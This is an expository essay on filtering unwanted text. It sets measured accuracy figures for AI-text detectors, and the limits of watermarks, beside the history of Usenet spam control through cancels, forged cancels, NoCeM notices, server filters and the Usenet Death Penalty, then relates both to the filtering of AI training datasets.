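Developers can no longer identify AI text by counting copies, so they have to look for signs of it within individual documents. Detectors mainly do this in two ways.

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as human-written, AI-edited or AI-generated. The open version of Pangram, the main detector in Visokay and colleagues' study of Common Crawl, is a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, trained further on such examples.

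A perplexity-ratio detector needs no labelled examples. It relies on AI text usually having low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict it. But perplexity also depends on the subject, since an AI-written story about a seal who repairs clocks contains unusual words. Binoculars, the best-known detector of this kind, therefore uses two similar models and divides the text's perplexity by a baseline, which is the perplexity of one model's predicted words under the other model. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

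Visokay and colleagues tested both on English pages from before 2022 and on texts that they knew language models had helped to write:

| Type of text | Open Pangram flags | Binoculars flags |
|---|---|---|
| Human: all English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Human: .com pages | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Human: .edu pages | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| Human: 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| Human: 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
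| Human: pages on the best-connected domains | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Human: pages in English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| AI: written entirely by a model, English | 72% | 73% |
| AI: written jointly by a person and a model, English | 94% | 34% |
| AI: written by a model, other languages | 36% | 15% |

The team set both detectors to flag 1% of human text in the test collections. On real English web pages, they flagged 3 to 4.5 times that share. The mistakes clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates were causing them. A filter could therefore remove most pages from a site with such a template and none from another site.

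Detectors also look better than they are when their makers test them on familiar material. The open Pangram model caught about 90% of AI-written English texts across all the benchmarks, but about 72% after the team removed the benchmarks that overlapped with its training examples. Binoculars caught 73% on the benchmark, but when the team fitted its statistical model to real web pages, Binoculars flagged AI pages about as often as human ones.

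Acting only when two detectors agree would reduce false flags, since the two rarely made the same mistake. Only 0.3% of the English-language pages from before 2022, including bilingual ones, were flagged by both. But if Binoculars flags AI pages on the real web no more often than human ones, requiring its agreement would also discard nearly all the correct flags.

Pangram's commercial version did much better. It flagged almost no pages from before 2022, and it caught about 87% of the English AI texts and 71% of those in other languages. Most of the test texts were from around 2023, so these rates don't measure how well it detects the latest models. Because Pangram charges by the word, the team checked only a sample of pages and at most 750 words of each.

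### What a false-positive rate means

A false-positive rate of 4.5% does not mean that 4.5% of flagged pages are human. That share depends on how common AI text is in the collection. If p is the share of pages that are AI, s the share of those that the detector catches and f its false-positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + sp).

The table below applies Visokay and colleagues' rounded estimates for August 2026 to 10,000 pages, assuming that the open detector catches 72% of AI pages. The last row is a hypothetical collection with very little AI text.

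| Collection | AI pages | AI pages flagged | Human pages flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-only pages, f = 4.5% | 3,300 | 2,376 | 302 | 11% |
| Pages in English and another language, f = 28.5% | 2,000 | 1,440 | 2,280 | 61% |
| .edu pages, f = 2.2% | 600 | 432 | 207 | 32% |
| Nearly all human, f = 4.5% | 100 | 72 | 446 | 86% |

So the same detector can be useful on general web pages and nearly useless on a collection written almost entirely by people. In old newspaper archives or a small hobby forum, most of the text it flags as AI will be human-written. A flag is weaker evidence in communities that have kept out more AI text.

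An average Common Crawl snapshot holds about 1.6 billion pages with enough text to test, and about 36% of recent pages are English-only. If two thirds of those are human-written, a detector with a 4.5% false-positive rate would wrongly flag roughly 17 million of them in a single snapshot. At the commercial detector's rate of about one in 10,000, the number would be under 40,000. That rate is based on only two mistakes, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

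### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer puts into a model's output so that software can recognise the output later. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed a scheme for text. Before the model chooses each word, or part of a word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then makes the green words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green words to detect the watermark.

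If half the vocabulary is green at each word, a person who doesn't know the key will use about 100 green words in a 200-word text, usually give or take 7. A text with 140 would occur by chance less than once in ten million times. A watermark's operator can therefore calculate the false-positive rate, while a detector's operator has to estimate it from old web pages. This is a big advantage, and it also makes a watermark safer to use where AI text is rare.

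If a developer keeps its watermark key secret, everyone else has to ask the developer to check each text. If the developer publishes the key, a spammer can reword a text until the pattern disappears. A key also detects only the output of models that use it, so someone filtering a crawl would need the cooperation of every major developer. Google began to watermark text from its Gemini app in 2024 with a method called SynthID, but anyone who runs a model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. Paraphrasing the text with another model also weakens the pattern.

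A watermark can support the claim that a particular model wrote a text, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that a person did. Spammers have the most reason to avoid them, so a filter that relied on watermarks would mostly remove text from people who weren't trying to hide anything.

### Judging by content and origin again

Usenet administrators were going beyond copy counting by the late 1990s. *Cleanfeed* checked for typical signs of spam programs and for the web addresses of known spammers. It also had a switch that turned off every test based on content, which its manual recommended for pleasing "paranoid lawyers, or paranoid customers". Siebenmann's server used the SBI, which is stricter than the BI for crossposted articles, and its policy was not to argue about this with people whose articles it rejected.

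Administrators could do this because they were only refusing articles on their own machines. Siebenmann explained that cancelling an article across Usenet required strictly objective criteria because cancels were easy to abuse, but that server owners could apply any rules they liked. Likewise, a developer may filter a training set by style, origin or anything else, because the page stays on the web for others to read. Wrongly dropping a few million pages from a crawl of billions does the developer little harm.

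The principle is weaker if most developers make the same choices. Many start from the same archive, and if they also used the same detector, a page that one of them wrongly excluded would be missing from nearly every model. The open Pangram model would most affect people who publish in English alongside another language, but it would also hurt people who use a chatbot to polish their own writing. In tests on jointly written documents, both Pangram versions flagged at least a quarter of those in which a chatbot had written less than a quarter of the text.

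Filters based on origin, such as those that favour well-connected domains or drop comments, don't need to guess who wrote each page, so spammers can't get past them by rewording a text. But they also exclude honest writers who have small sites or write only in other people's threads, however good their work is.

A wrong judgement does more harm when it falls on a named person. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review a few days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI. Visokay and colleagues, who describe the case, warned against treating any detector's score as proof of authorship. People on Usenet who disputed a cancellation for spam could ask to see the copies and count them, but an author whose work a detector flags has nothing comparable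 to check.

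## Cancel messages, forged cancels and signed notices

The Breidbart Index let Usenet's volunteers agree on which articles to remove, but they still had to get thousands of independent servers to delete them. They used the cancel message, which Usenet's designers had meant for authors withdrawing their own articles.

### How a cancel worked

An author who regretted an article pressed a key in the newsreader, and this happened next:

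1. The newsreader posted a new article with an extra header line, "Control: cancel", followed by the Message-ID of the article to delete.
2. The new article spread by flooding, like any other.
3. Each server that received it filed a copy in a special newsgroup called control, looked up the Message-ID and deleted the article.
4. The server passed the cancel to its neighbours whether or not it had seen the article, because, as *The cancel Message* (1996) explains, a delayed article might still be on its way. If the article turned up later, the server ignored it.

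None of these steps established who had sent the cancel. The address on a cancel was supposed to match the one on the article, but senders filled in the address themselves, and anyone could copy the author's. Grossman (1997), in *net.wars*, a book about the internet's early conflicts, therefore treated every third-party cancel as a forgery, including the welcome ones.

Skirvin reprinted one of these. In June 1997 Chris Lewis deleted an advertisement for photographs from alt.recovery.aa, a group for recovering alcoholics. The cancel's Sender line had the advertiser's address, and its From and X-Cancelled-By lines had Lewis's. In the text, Lewis listed addresses for complaints about the advertiser and reported 1,041 copies from that account so far, 503 of them that day.

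### How volunteers took it over

After the green card advertisement of April 1994, the Norwegian programmer Arnt Gulbrandsen wrote a cancelbot, a program that finds articles matching a pattern and sends a cancel message for each. When Canter and Siegel began a second round of advertising that June, Gulbrandsen cancelled the posts within minutes. Techdirt credits the tool with helping to establish that removing spam was acceptable.

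Cancelmoose made this a regular service in mid-1994, posting a public notice of the cancellations and responding quickly to criticism. The Jargon File's entry on *Cancelmoose* reports near-unanimous support from readers of the three newsgroups where the notices appeared. In December 1994 Michael Wolff advertised a book called *Net Chat* in 150 newsgroups. According to Goldman's *War of the Cancelbots*, Cancelmoose deleted every copy of the ad a few days later. Goldman called Cancelmoose a "silent, benevolent censor" and worried about who would use the same tool next.

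Other volunteers joined in and got in one another's way. Grossman recalls the havoc after an advertisement for a thigh cream called Skinny Dip, when several people set up cancelbots independently. The cancellers then settled on some conventions, which Skirvin describes:

- The canceller gives an e-mail address in the cancel and answers complaints sent there.
- The canceller forms the cancel's own Message-ID by putting "cancel." in front of the original one. Two people who cancel the same article then produce the same identifier, and the servers' history check discards the second cancel.
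- The canceller adds the name of an imaginary server to the Path line. "Cyberspam" marks every cancel of this kind, and further names mark particular types, such as "mmfcancel" for MAKE MONEY FAST and "bincancel" for binaries posted to text groups.

The imaginary names let a site opt out of spam cancels, because a server does not accept an article whose Path already includes its name. An administrator could list "cyberspam" as another name for their own server, and the software would then refuse those cancels.

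Sites received cancels by default, and individual newsgroups had no way to opt out. When users re-created the free.* hierarchy in July 1998 with a rule against cancels, some cancellers were outraged that anyone had told them what to do without discussing it first. Others asked how cancellers who ignored a hierarchy's rules were any better than vandals. Skirvin recorded the question as unsettled.

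Cancellers normally had to check that a message had passed the threshold before they deleted it, which took a long time by hand. As of 1999, the only exception was MAKE MONEY FAST, which they had declared "cancel on sight". This saved a lot of work, but it replaced a count that anyone could verify with one person's judgement that an article was a version of the scheme.

### What cancelling cost

A cancel names a single Message-ID, so volunteers had to send one for each copy. Cancelling the 5,500 or so copies of the green card advertisement would have taken about 5,500 more articles, which every server would also have had to receive, store and pass on. That is why spam and cancels each made up 40% of the traffic in the August 1997 count.

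Grossman reports that cancellers identified about 275,000 spams in October 1996, up from 100,000 a year earlier. Templeton's *How to authenticate cancel messages today* estimates that authors sent about 1,000 cancels a day for their own articles. If that was roughly true in August 1997, when a single day's traffic included some 400,000 cancels, about one cancel in 400 served the command's original purpose of letting authors withdraw their own articles.

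Cancels also came too late to save any capacity. In November 1998 Garzik, in *Re: Hold on to your news servers*, told other network operators that most articles reached well-connected sites within a minute of posting and almost all arrived within 15 minutes. By the time a cancel followed, the servers had usually stored the spam and passed it on. Cancelling spared readers, but it added to the load on servers. Garzik also described an arms race in which spammers responded to faster cancelling by posting more articles, more quickly. Garzik was arguing against a plan for a new cancelling service, but the point about timing follows from how flooding works.

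Cancelbot mistakes could be large. One misconfigured bot deleted everything from Netcom, then a major provider. Cancellers mostly refused to share their programs, and Skirvin compared giving one away to "handing out loaded guns with no safeties". Skirvin also advised anyone starting out to expect floods of hostile e-mail and attempted break-ins, and to have a good lawyer.

By the late 1990s, a program called Cosmo Roadkill was cancelling most of Usenet's spam on its own. People kept finding faults in it, but its operator, "Uncle Roadkill", never answered complaints and couldn't be dismissed because nobody had appointed them. The standard labels identified the type of cancel but not its sender, so a site that used them to refuse Cosmo Roadkill's cancels lost everyone else's too.

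### Forged cancels

Around Christmas 1994, someone began deleting articles from alt.religion.scientology, mostly those that discussed the Church of Scientology's secret scriptures. Volunteers who called themselves the Rabbit Hunters studied server logs and traced the cancels to an account named "bstone" at a Californian provider, according to Westword's *Hunting Rabbits, Serving Spam*. One night they watched the user connect to 20 or 30 servers, looking for one that would accept the cancel command. The provider disabled the account, but the cancels continued from new accounts, some with a note claiming copyright violations. The Church denied any involvement, and one of the hunters conceded that they had no proof of who was responsible.

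The cancels drew attention to the material they were meant to hide. Dick Cleek, one of the hunters, estimated that the group had at least 65,000 readers a month and thought half of them had come out of outrage at the deletions. Others forged cancels for posts on other subjects. In October 1995, Graves's *Forged cancels of posts critical of Microsoft* reported cancels that appeared to come through machines at MCI or NASA.

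In late September 1996, attackers deleted more than 30,000 messages in a few days. *Cancelbots in the news* (Smith, 1996) relays a San Francisco Examiner story about the attack. The targets included groups used by gay people, Jews, Muslims and feminists. The attackers copied the cancellers' labelling system, inventing Path names that contained slurs, and "geekcancel" for the computing groups. A provider in Oklahoma cut off one customer, and Chris Lewis reposted nearly all the deleted messages.

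The anonymous programmer HipCrime went further by releasing NewsAgent, a program that anyone could use to send cancels, arguing that "if one may cancel, all may cancel". Its first targets were moderated groups and groups for administrators. Once enough sites could recognise its cancels, HipCrime switched to Supersedes, a header line that replaces an old article with a new one, and overwrote people's messages with random text.

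Later versions sent forged commands that created thousands of bogus newsgroups on servers nobody was watching. Servers that required a valid signature for such commands did not create the groups, but the forgeries still used their processor time, as one administrator complained in an exchange that Don Lewis joined (*Flood of control messages*, 1999).

### Undoing cancels, and switching them off

The critics of Scientology responded with a program called Lazarus, which watched the control newsgroup and posted a message in alt.religion.scientology whenever a cancel message targeted a post there, so the author knew to repost it.

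Chris Lewis wrote Dave the Resurrector, a program that reposted articles cancelled in the administrators' newsgroups, after the spammer Kevin Lipsitz had cancelled complaints about his own spam. It did not repost articles cancelled by recognised spam cancellers, and it normally stopped after 30 reposts in one run so that nobody could use it to cause a flood. But it could not tell a real author from a forger, so it also reposted articles that their authors wanted to withdraw. Skirvin acknowledged this drawback.

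Some administrators stopped obeying cancels, including those at America Online and the Usenet archive Deja News. Dave Hayes, who opposed all cancelling, published a patch (1996) that stopped a server from passing cancels on. Many operators of "open" servers, which let strangers post, closed them because most attacks came from such servers. A site that ignored all cancels was safe from forged ones, but it kept the spam and its users could not cancel their own posts.

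A cancel could also carry proof that it came from the author. Simon Lyall proposed a method called Cancel-Lock in 1998, and Baeuerle (2018), in *Cancel-Locks in Netnews Articles*, turned it into an internet standard. It works like this:

1. The author's software keeps a long random secret, s. For an article with Message-ID m, it computes a key, K = HMAC(s, m). HMAC is a function that mixes the two into a string that nobody can work out without s.
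2. The software computes a hash of K and puts it in the article's header as the lock. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the lock to K.
3. To cancel the article, the author sends K in the cancel message. Each server hashes K and deletes the article only if the result matches the lock.

Each article has its own key, so publishing one key doesn't expose the others. The lock shows only that the same person sent both messages, not who that person is, so it suits anonymous authors. A moderator or the first server to handle an article can also add a lock, which lets them withdraw the article later.

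Cancel-Lock has a small weakness. A forger can copy the key from a genuine cancel and use it in a false replacement for the same article, which servers would accept if they received it before the cancel. A more serious problem for spam control is that the method covers only people who handled the article when it was posted, so a volunteer who wants to delete a stranger's spam has no key.

It also spread very slowly. Baeuerle noted in 2018, nearly 20 years after Lyall's draft, that newsreaders from the last millennium were still in heavy use. Templeton had foreseen this and proposed that a few dozen of the busiest servers refuse to pass on old-style cancels. A couple of trusted sites would e-mail the sender of each one to ask for confirmation, so people with old software wouldn't have to upgrade. Many servers still accepted unauthenticated cancels by default in 2024, so Usenet evidently didn't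 adopt his proposal widely.

### NoCeM

Cancelmoose had meanwhile stopped cancelling and developed NoCeM (pronounced "no see 'em"). An issuer posts a notice, signed with a private key, that lists the Message-IDs of unwanted articles and states the type of abuse. A server or newsreader checks the signature against the keys its owner has installed, and hides or deletes the articles only if the owner trusts that issuer for that type of abuse. A single notice can list many articles, so issuers don't need a separate message for each copy. An early guide, *netabuse part2*, introduced NoCeM as "an end to all this spam, and an end to all this cancelling", though at that time only one newsreader, for Unix, could use it.

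Six issuers were still publishing notices for all of Usenet in January 2024, according to faq (2024), in *NoCeM*:

| Issuer | What the notices list |
|---|---|
| bleachbot | Spam with a Breidbart Index of 20 or more, and floods |
| nocembot | Spam, "clearly malicious" articles and well-known flooders |
| Eternal September | Drug, card and casino advertisements from Google Groups, and conversations faked by bots |
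| nono le petit robot | Articles flagged by SpamAssassin, an e-mail filter, sorted into four grades of reliability, plus a few chosen by hand |
| i2pn2 | Spam posted by bots and flagged by SpamAssassin |
| chmurka.net | A flood of Thai posts from Google Groups |

Only bleachbot's description still mentions the old threshold. The other issuers judge by content or origin, and cancels sent on those grounds would have caused a revolt. A NoCeM issuer can use any rule, because administrators who dislike it can ignore the notices. For example, the FAQ recommended only the most reliable SpamAssassin grade for every server and left the other grades to each administrator.

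### Why NoCeM stayed partial

A newly installed news server carries out cancels but ignores NoCeM notices. InterNetNews' *perl-nocem*, the 2025 manual for the NoCeM program that comes with that widely used news server, states that "by default, no PGP keys are installed, so nobody is trusted". An administrator who wants to use the notices must install signature-checking software, import the key of each trusted issuer, check the list of issuers and types, connect the program to the newsgroup where the notices appear, and test the result. These steps are not hard, but administrators have to know that NoCeM exists and care enough to read each issuer's policy.

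Server operators also have to change their settings to refuse cancels. The FAQ gives the example of news.usenet.ovh, whose operators had to do this to block a cancelbot with a history of abuse. NoCeM's designers made it optional to protect local choice, but many sites never made a choice. Servers whose owners pay little attention usually keep the defaults, so they obey cancels from strangers and ignore notices from careful volunteers.

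Readers could have used NoCeM notices without waiting for their server, but few newsreaders supported them. Gnus did, and it came with a list of trusted issuers, but the feature was off by default (Gnus Manual, *NoCeM*). Skirvin wrote in 1999 that fewer sites honoured NoCeM notices than cancels.

The FAQ reports that most servers now reject spam cancels. The published notices and maintained software are good evidence that some administrators rely on NoCeM, but nobody seems to have counted how many.

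### False removal requests on today's web

Search companies receive removal requests from strangers too. When a page drops out of a search index, it also disappears from the answers of any chatbot that relies on that index, so a false request can remove a page from retrieval much as a forged cancel removed a post from a newsgroup. US copyright law encourages search companies to remove pages before investigating, because it protects them from liability if they act promptly on a notice. In November 2023 Google sued two men, accusing them of filing fraudulent copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, many of them belonging to competing sellers.

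In July 2025 the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US nonprofit, described an attack that removed one of its articles from Google's search results without a copyright claim. Google has a tool that lets anyone report a search result as out of date. Somebody submitted the article's address with some lowercase letters capitalized. The altered address led nowhere, so Google treated the page as gone and dropped the real article from its results. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it. As with Usenet cancels, the system had accepted a deletion request without checking whether the sender had any right to make it.

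Usenet's administrators once tolerated "copyright cancels" as well, but Skirvin reports that they gave up the practice, partly because many sites ignored cancels and partly because the administrators did not want to be involved in legal matters. The Church of Scientology later turned to copyright notices instead. In 2002 it got Google to remove pages from a critic's website, and after the outcry Google began sending the notices it received to a public archive, now called Lumen. Lumen serves the same purpose as Lazarus, since people can look up who asked for a page to be removed.

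A wrongful removal is easier to reverse on the web than on Usenet, because one company can restore the page for everyone. But it also hides the page from far more people, because an article cancelled on Usenet survived on any server that ignored cancels.

Unlike Usenet posts, pages in a training archive such as Common Crawl's old files are hard for anyone to get deleted, including the people who wrote them. In November 2025 The Atlantic reported that articles were still in the archive after publishers had asked for their removal, and Common Crawl's director said the file format was not designed for deletion. This protects the archive from forged cancels, but it also denies authors the right of withdrawal that cancels were invented to provide.

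### Who honours labels, blocklists and provenance records

The web also has counterparts to NoCeM, in which outsiders publish a judgement and each operator decides whether to use it. The evidence that anyone does is best for blocklists:

- In July 2025 the search engine DuckDuckGo added an option to hide AI-generated images. It relies on lists of websites that volunteers maintain for ad-blocking software, and users can choose whether to apply it.
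- RedPajama-V2, an open training dataset from 2023, comes with dozens of labels for its documents. One of them gives the category of the website in a blocklist kept by a university in Toulouse. The dataset's makers left it to each user to decide what to drop.
- The builders of FineWeb remove pages from adult and malicious sites with the help of a blocklist.
- The developers of TildeOpen left out the Pravda network's sites.

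These are open projects or public features, and outsiders can't tell which lists, if any, the large commercial developers use. None of the lists above is signed the way a NoCeM notice is, and a developer usually copies a list once instead of following the issuer's updates.

A standard called C2PA lets cameras and AI generators attach a signed record to an image or video file, stating how they made it. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and it put the notice in the description. This was a single video, but it directly tested whether platforms act on the records. Most text pages in a crawl carry no such record.

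The closest thing to a measurement of voluntary compliance is data on how often AI crawlers ignore site owners' instructions in robots.txt. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers, found that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored these instructions in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit profits when publishers worry about crawlers, and its figures cover only its customers' sites. Still, they suggest that most crawlers follow a simple request when checking for it is standard practice, and that compliance can fall quickly.

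Blocklists have spread further than NoCeM did, probably because dataset builders include them in their filtering code. Anyone who reuses the code gets the lists by default, along with any mistakes in them. Google researchers filtered C4, a widely used training dataset, with a list of banned words that employees of the photo agency Shutterstock had compiled for another purpose. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that the list had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, including harmless pages that mentioned gay people. The NoCeM program for news servers has an option to save a copy of everything each issuer's notices delete, so that the administrator can look for false positives. A dataset builder who did the same with a borrowed list could catch such errors before training.

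## Server filters and pressure on providers

Cancels and NoCeM notices dealt with spam that servers had already accepted. In the late 1990s more administrators began using filters to refuse spam on arrival. A volunteer who cancelled an article removed it from every server that obeyed cancels, but a filter mainly protected the site that ran it, so each site had to set up its own.

### How the filters worked

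*Cleanfeed* checked each article before the server wrote it to disk or offered it to its neighbours. Counting identical texts by checksum was only one of its tests. According to its manual, it also looked for:

- Similar headers. The filter counted articles that came from the same machine with the same number of lines, and articles that shared an author, a subject line and a length. These counts could catch an advertisement whose wording changed from copy to copy, as long as its length did not.
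- Articles in the wrong place. It refused articles whose replies would go to too many newsgroups, with a limit of six for groups about jobs and things for sale. It also refused encoded files of more than 15 lines in text groups.
- Known spammers. Besides a long list of their domain names, it had a rule against links to any site whose name was typical of the pornography trade. Nixon admitted that this rule was "a little aggressive".
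- Floods of replacements. If one machine sent too many articles with the Supersedes header, which HipCrime had used to overwrite people's messages, the filter dropped the rest.

The header counts were wrong more often than the checksums, so Nixon advised setting a higher limit for the header counts. Every article from an AOL customer listed the same machine, so the filter had to exempt AOL from one of the counts. For sites that also ran Spam Hippo, another filter that counted copies, Nixon suggested keeping both counts but having *Cleanfeed* track fewer articles.

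Setting up the filter took some skill. An administrator with an older version of the InterNetNews server had to patch its source code, rebuild it and install a separate checksum module. The filter kept its record of recent articles in memory, so catching more spam took more memory.

A strict filter also needed constant attention. At the University of Toronto, Siebenmann's team had no automatic way to recognise job recruiters, so they read misc.jobs.offered and added new ones to the filter by name. They blocked a website after its advertisements set off the spam detector twice. They also refused everything from servers that let strangers post. They usually found these servers by checking which sites sent the most rejected articles. Because the checksum covered only the body, the filter treated all empty articles as copies of one another and was likely to reject them, which the team considered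 desirable.

Local control let administrators respond quickly to an attack. In March 2002 the mailbox of Sylvain Robitaille, who ran the news server at Concordia University in Montreal, was overflowing with notices about forged commands to create newsgroups with "hipcrime" in their names. According to *Control message abuse* (Robitaille, 2002), he first told the server to ignore the commands, but it still stored them and passed them on to neighbouring servers. He then added a few lines to the *Cleanfeed* filter, which stopped 3,474 of the commands over one weekend. Robitaille wrote that the rule would be easy enough to change if the attackers switched to "hopcrime".

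Sites had a selfish reason to filter spam. Siebenmann, in *utgpu Usenet antispam measures*, reported that filtering made the server run better, and told other administrators that they could probably keep articles for longer if they filtered too. The University of Toronto's *GPU Usenet spam reports* divided each day's traffic into spam cancels, other rejected articles and accepted articles, and described the first two as useless. Based on the proportions one administrator reported in August 1997, a site that filtered this way would have kept only 200,000 of a million messages. It would still have had to receive most of the rest, because the filter needed an article's text to compute its checksum.

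A site with a filter had little need of volunteers. The Toronto server refused cancels for articles it had already rejected. Neighbouring servers benefited slightly because it didn't pass the spam on to them, but flooding usually brought them the same articles by another route. Other organisations gave up on Usenet. In *Hold on to your news servers*, the 1998 discussion among network operators in which Garzik took part, one company described banning Usenet about four years earlier, partly because the cancel wars over Scientology were overloading its servers.

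### The strike of April 1998

On 3 April 1998 Chris Lewis and about 40 other volunteers stopped cancelling spam. They complained that more and more sites were turning off cancels while "implicitly relying on the spam cancelers" to remove much of the spam before it reached them, according to InternetNews' *Anti-Spam Moratorium Targets ISPs*. Lewis added that too many providers were slow to act against their own customers. The volunteers said they had always wanted to make themselves unnecessary, and hoped the stoppage would push providers to install filters.

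InternetNews warned that servers not using NoCeM would slow down and might crash. A week into the strike, reports of the increase in spam ranged from 20% to 400%. The extra spam overwhelmed some small servers that had no filters, but Usenet as a whole kept working, largely because Cosmo Roadkill, the automatic canceller that removed most of the spam, kept running during the strike. The volunteers went back to work after about two weeks. Lewis thought they had drawn attention to the problem and pushed smaller providers to filter, but there is no count of how many did.

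The strike is a poor natural experiment on free riding. Part of a shared service stopped on a known date, but the most important volunteer never stopped. The figures of 20% and 400% also came from different sites, which probably had different filters and carried different newsgroups. The amount of spam varied from week to week, so even a single site's figure can't be attributed to the strike alone.

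The strike also mostly hurt the wrong people, the administrators who had been cooperating with the volunteers by obeying cancels. Sites that had turned off cancels lost little when the cancels stopped, because they had not been deleting anything.

The strikers believed that the other sites benefited indirectly, because a neighbouring site that had already deleted an article would not pass it on. But if most cancels arrived too late to stop an article spreading, as Garzik argued, these sites benefited less than the strikers thought. Cancelling may also have helped every site by discouraging spammers, whose posts disappeared, but this effect would probably have taken more than two weeks to wear off.

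Judging by the strikers' own figures, a complete meltdown was unlikely. If cancels made up 40% of messages, stopping all of them would have cut traffic by 40%, as long as spammers posted no more than before. But the uncancelled spam would have stayed on disk until it expired, which may be why small servers suffered.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a group can get a shared good despite widespread free riding if one member wants it enough to provide it alone. Cosmo Roadkill's operator fits this description, and providing the good took little effort because a program did the work. But this left Usenet dependent on one anonymous person. The strikers could not withdraw their work from only the sites that took advantage of it.

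### The Usenet Death Penalty

Volunteers had a more precise way to put pressure on a provider, called the Usenet Death Penalty. They treated every message posted through the provider as spam, whoever had written it. By convention, this was a last resort. Volunteers first complained to the provider, then argued the case in the newsgroups about network abuse, and finally announced a starting date, usually about a week ahead.

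If the provider still did nothing, they could carry out the penalty in two ways. In an active penalty, a few volunteers cancelled all of the provider's messages, which removed them from every server that obeyed cancels. In a passive penalty, each administrator listed the provider's server as another name for their own, which made their server refuse the provider's messages. Servers could be made to refuse spam cancels the same way. Karl Kleinpaste had written the first program for this in 1990, in 28 lines.

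The best-documented case is UUNET in August 1997. Dennis McClain-Furmansky, who spoke for the organisers, told CNN that about half of all spam cancels were for messages from UUNET's dial-up accounts. That would be about 200,000 of the 400,000 cancels counted that day. Brian Moore, who ran a British site's news feed, had sent UUNET about 50 complaints in a week and received only form letters. Bell Atlantic had avoided the same penalty a few weeks earlier by acting as soon as it was warned.

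UUNET responded with a press release on 5 August and a notice to customers the next day, both forwarded in *UUNET Toughens Anti Spamming Policy* (Sprickman, 1997). It called the penalty indiscriminate and probably illegal, and promised to refer it to the police. It also announced that it would trace the source of spam, stop relaying other people's e-mail and block newsgroup posts from anyone it could not identify. The last measure would stop its single-user dial-up customers from posting through its news servers until it had a login system. UUNET added that over 99% of its spam investigations involved resellers, companies that bought its service and sold it on, so the spammers were often not its direct customers.

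The organisers lifted the penalty on 6 August, after five days. In *Vigilantes Grant UUNET Stay of Execution* (1997), McClain-Furmansky attributed the drop in spam to UUNET's own action, restraint by its users, more filtering and cancelling elsewhere, and spammers moving to other providers. Spam that had only moved to another provider was still a problem for everybody else.

The later cases in the table come mainly from InternetNews' *Activists Pressure Netcom to Stop Spam* (1998) and *Usenet Death Penalty Called for @Home* (2000), and The Register's *Excite@Home escapes Usenet Death Penalty* (2000) and *blueyonder escapes Usenet death row* (2002).

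| Provider | Penalty | What the provider changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompuServe, November 1997 | In force for one day | Took measures against spam and added a rule against it to its terms of use | Organisers satisfied |
| Netcom, February 1998 | Warning only | Installed software to stop bulk posting | Fell from the top three sources of spam to outside the top 20 in about a week |
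| VSNL and SILNET, India, December 1999 | In force briefly | Blocked the route a user had been taking to send rogue cancels | Organisers satisfied |
| Excite@Home, January 2000 | Warning only | Began scanning customers' computers for the faulty settings that let spammers hide behind them | Spam fell to about a tenth of its level a week earlier |
| Telewest's blueyonder, May 2002 | Warning only | Stopped all its subscribers' posts from leaving its network and scanned for open servers | No posts left its network |

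The threat seems to have worked better than anything else the volunteers tried. Netcom's problem came from fewer than six of its 500,000 customers, who were posting 20,000 to 40,000 copies of spam a day. If that was their combined total, they produced 5% to 10% as much spam as all of Usenet carried on 1 August 1997. A provider could close a handful of accounts with far less work than thousands of sites needed to filter out the spam.

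However, most of the evidence of success comes from the organisers, who had no independent counts and had good reason to say they had succeeded. Providers that resisted also got less publicity than those that gave in. A newsgroup moderator who banned posts from the provider ACSI complained that a month under the penalty had produced little except an automatic reply to complaints and a written policy.

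Every penalty also punished customers who had done nothing wrong. Netcom had about 100,000 of them for each spammer. At Excite@Home, the penalty would have covered subscribers of the Canadian companies Rogers and Shaw, although its organiser, David Ritz, conceded that both generally dealt with complaints quickly. Dave Hayes, who opposed cancelling, told CNN that the UUNET case was "by far the worst censorship action" the net had seen.

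The organisers intended innocent customers to feel the loss, because customers could complain to the provider in a way strangers could not. McClain-Furmansky wanted UUNET's users to demand better service for their $20 a month. The head of a group of 250 Excite@Home customers in Connecticut supported the penalty for the same reason. UUNET and blueyonder responded by blocking customers' posts themselves, so even a successful threat could leave innocent people unable to post for a while.

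Providers could charge spammers instead. EarthLink's 1997 terms included a $200 penalty for spamming, and Fair (1997), in *potentially profitable spam countermeasures*, reported hearing that abuse fell dramatically afterward. This is second-hand, but the reasoning is sound, since $200 is a lot to someone who could otherwise send extra copies for free. The penalty only works on customers whose credit cards the provider can charge.

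### Private filters and shared datasets

AI developers are in much the same position as the Toronto server. Each pays for its own filtering and gets cleaner data, so free riding gives it no reason to filter too little for its own use. Free riding matters more for the resources developers share, which are Common Crawl, open datasets such as FineWeb and Dolma, and the code and blocklists published with them. Anyone can use these without contributing, and most users do. The Atlantic reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023, which is very little compared with what either company spends on training.

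Published filters have a big advantage over cancels, which volunteers had to send separately for every copy of a spam message. A team building an open dataset filters a crawl once, and thousands of people can download the result or rerun the code on the next crawl. Nixon likewise wrote one filter for many sites to run, but with an open dataset, developers can also take the finished data.

A private filter on a crawl helps others even less than a private filter on Usenet did. The Toronto and Concordia servers stopped passing the spam along, but when an AI company drops a content farm from its training set, the farm stays on the web and in Common Crawl for the next developer to deal with. Siebenmann's team also published daily reports and, when they had time, wrote to the providers whose customers were spamming. They warned providers not to treat the reports and messages as a substitute for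 watching their own users. AI companies rarely publish lists of the sites they reject, because they would have to give up a competitive advantage and might face complaints from the sites.

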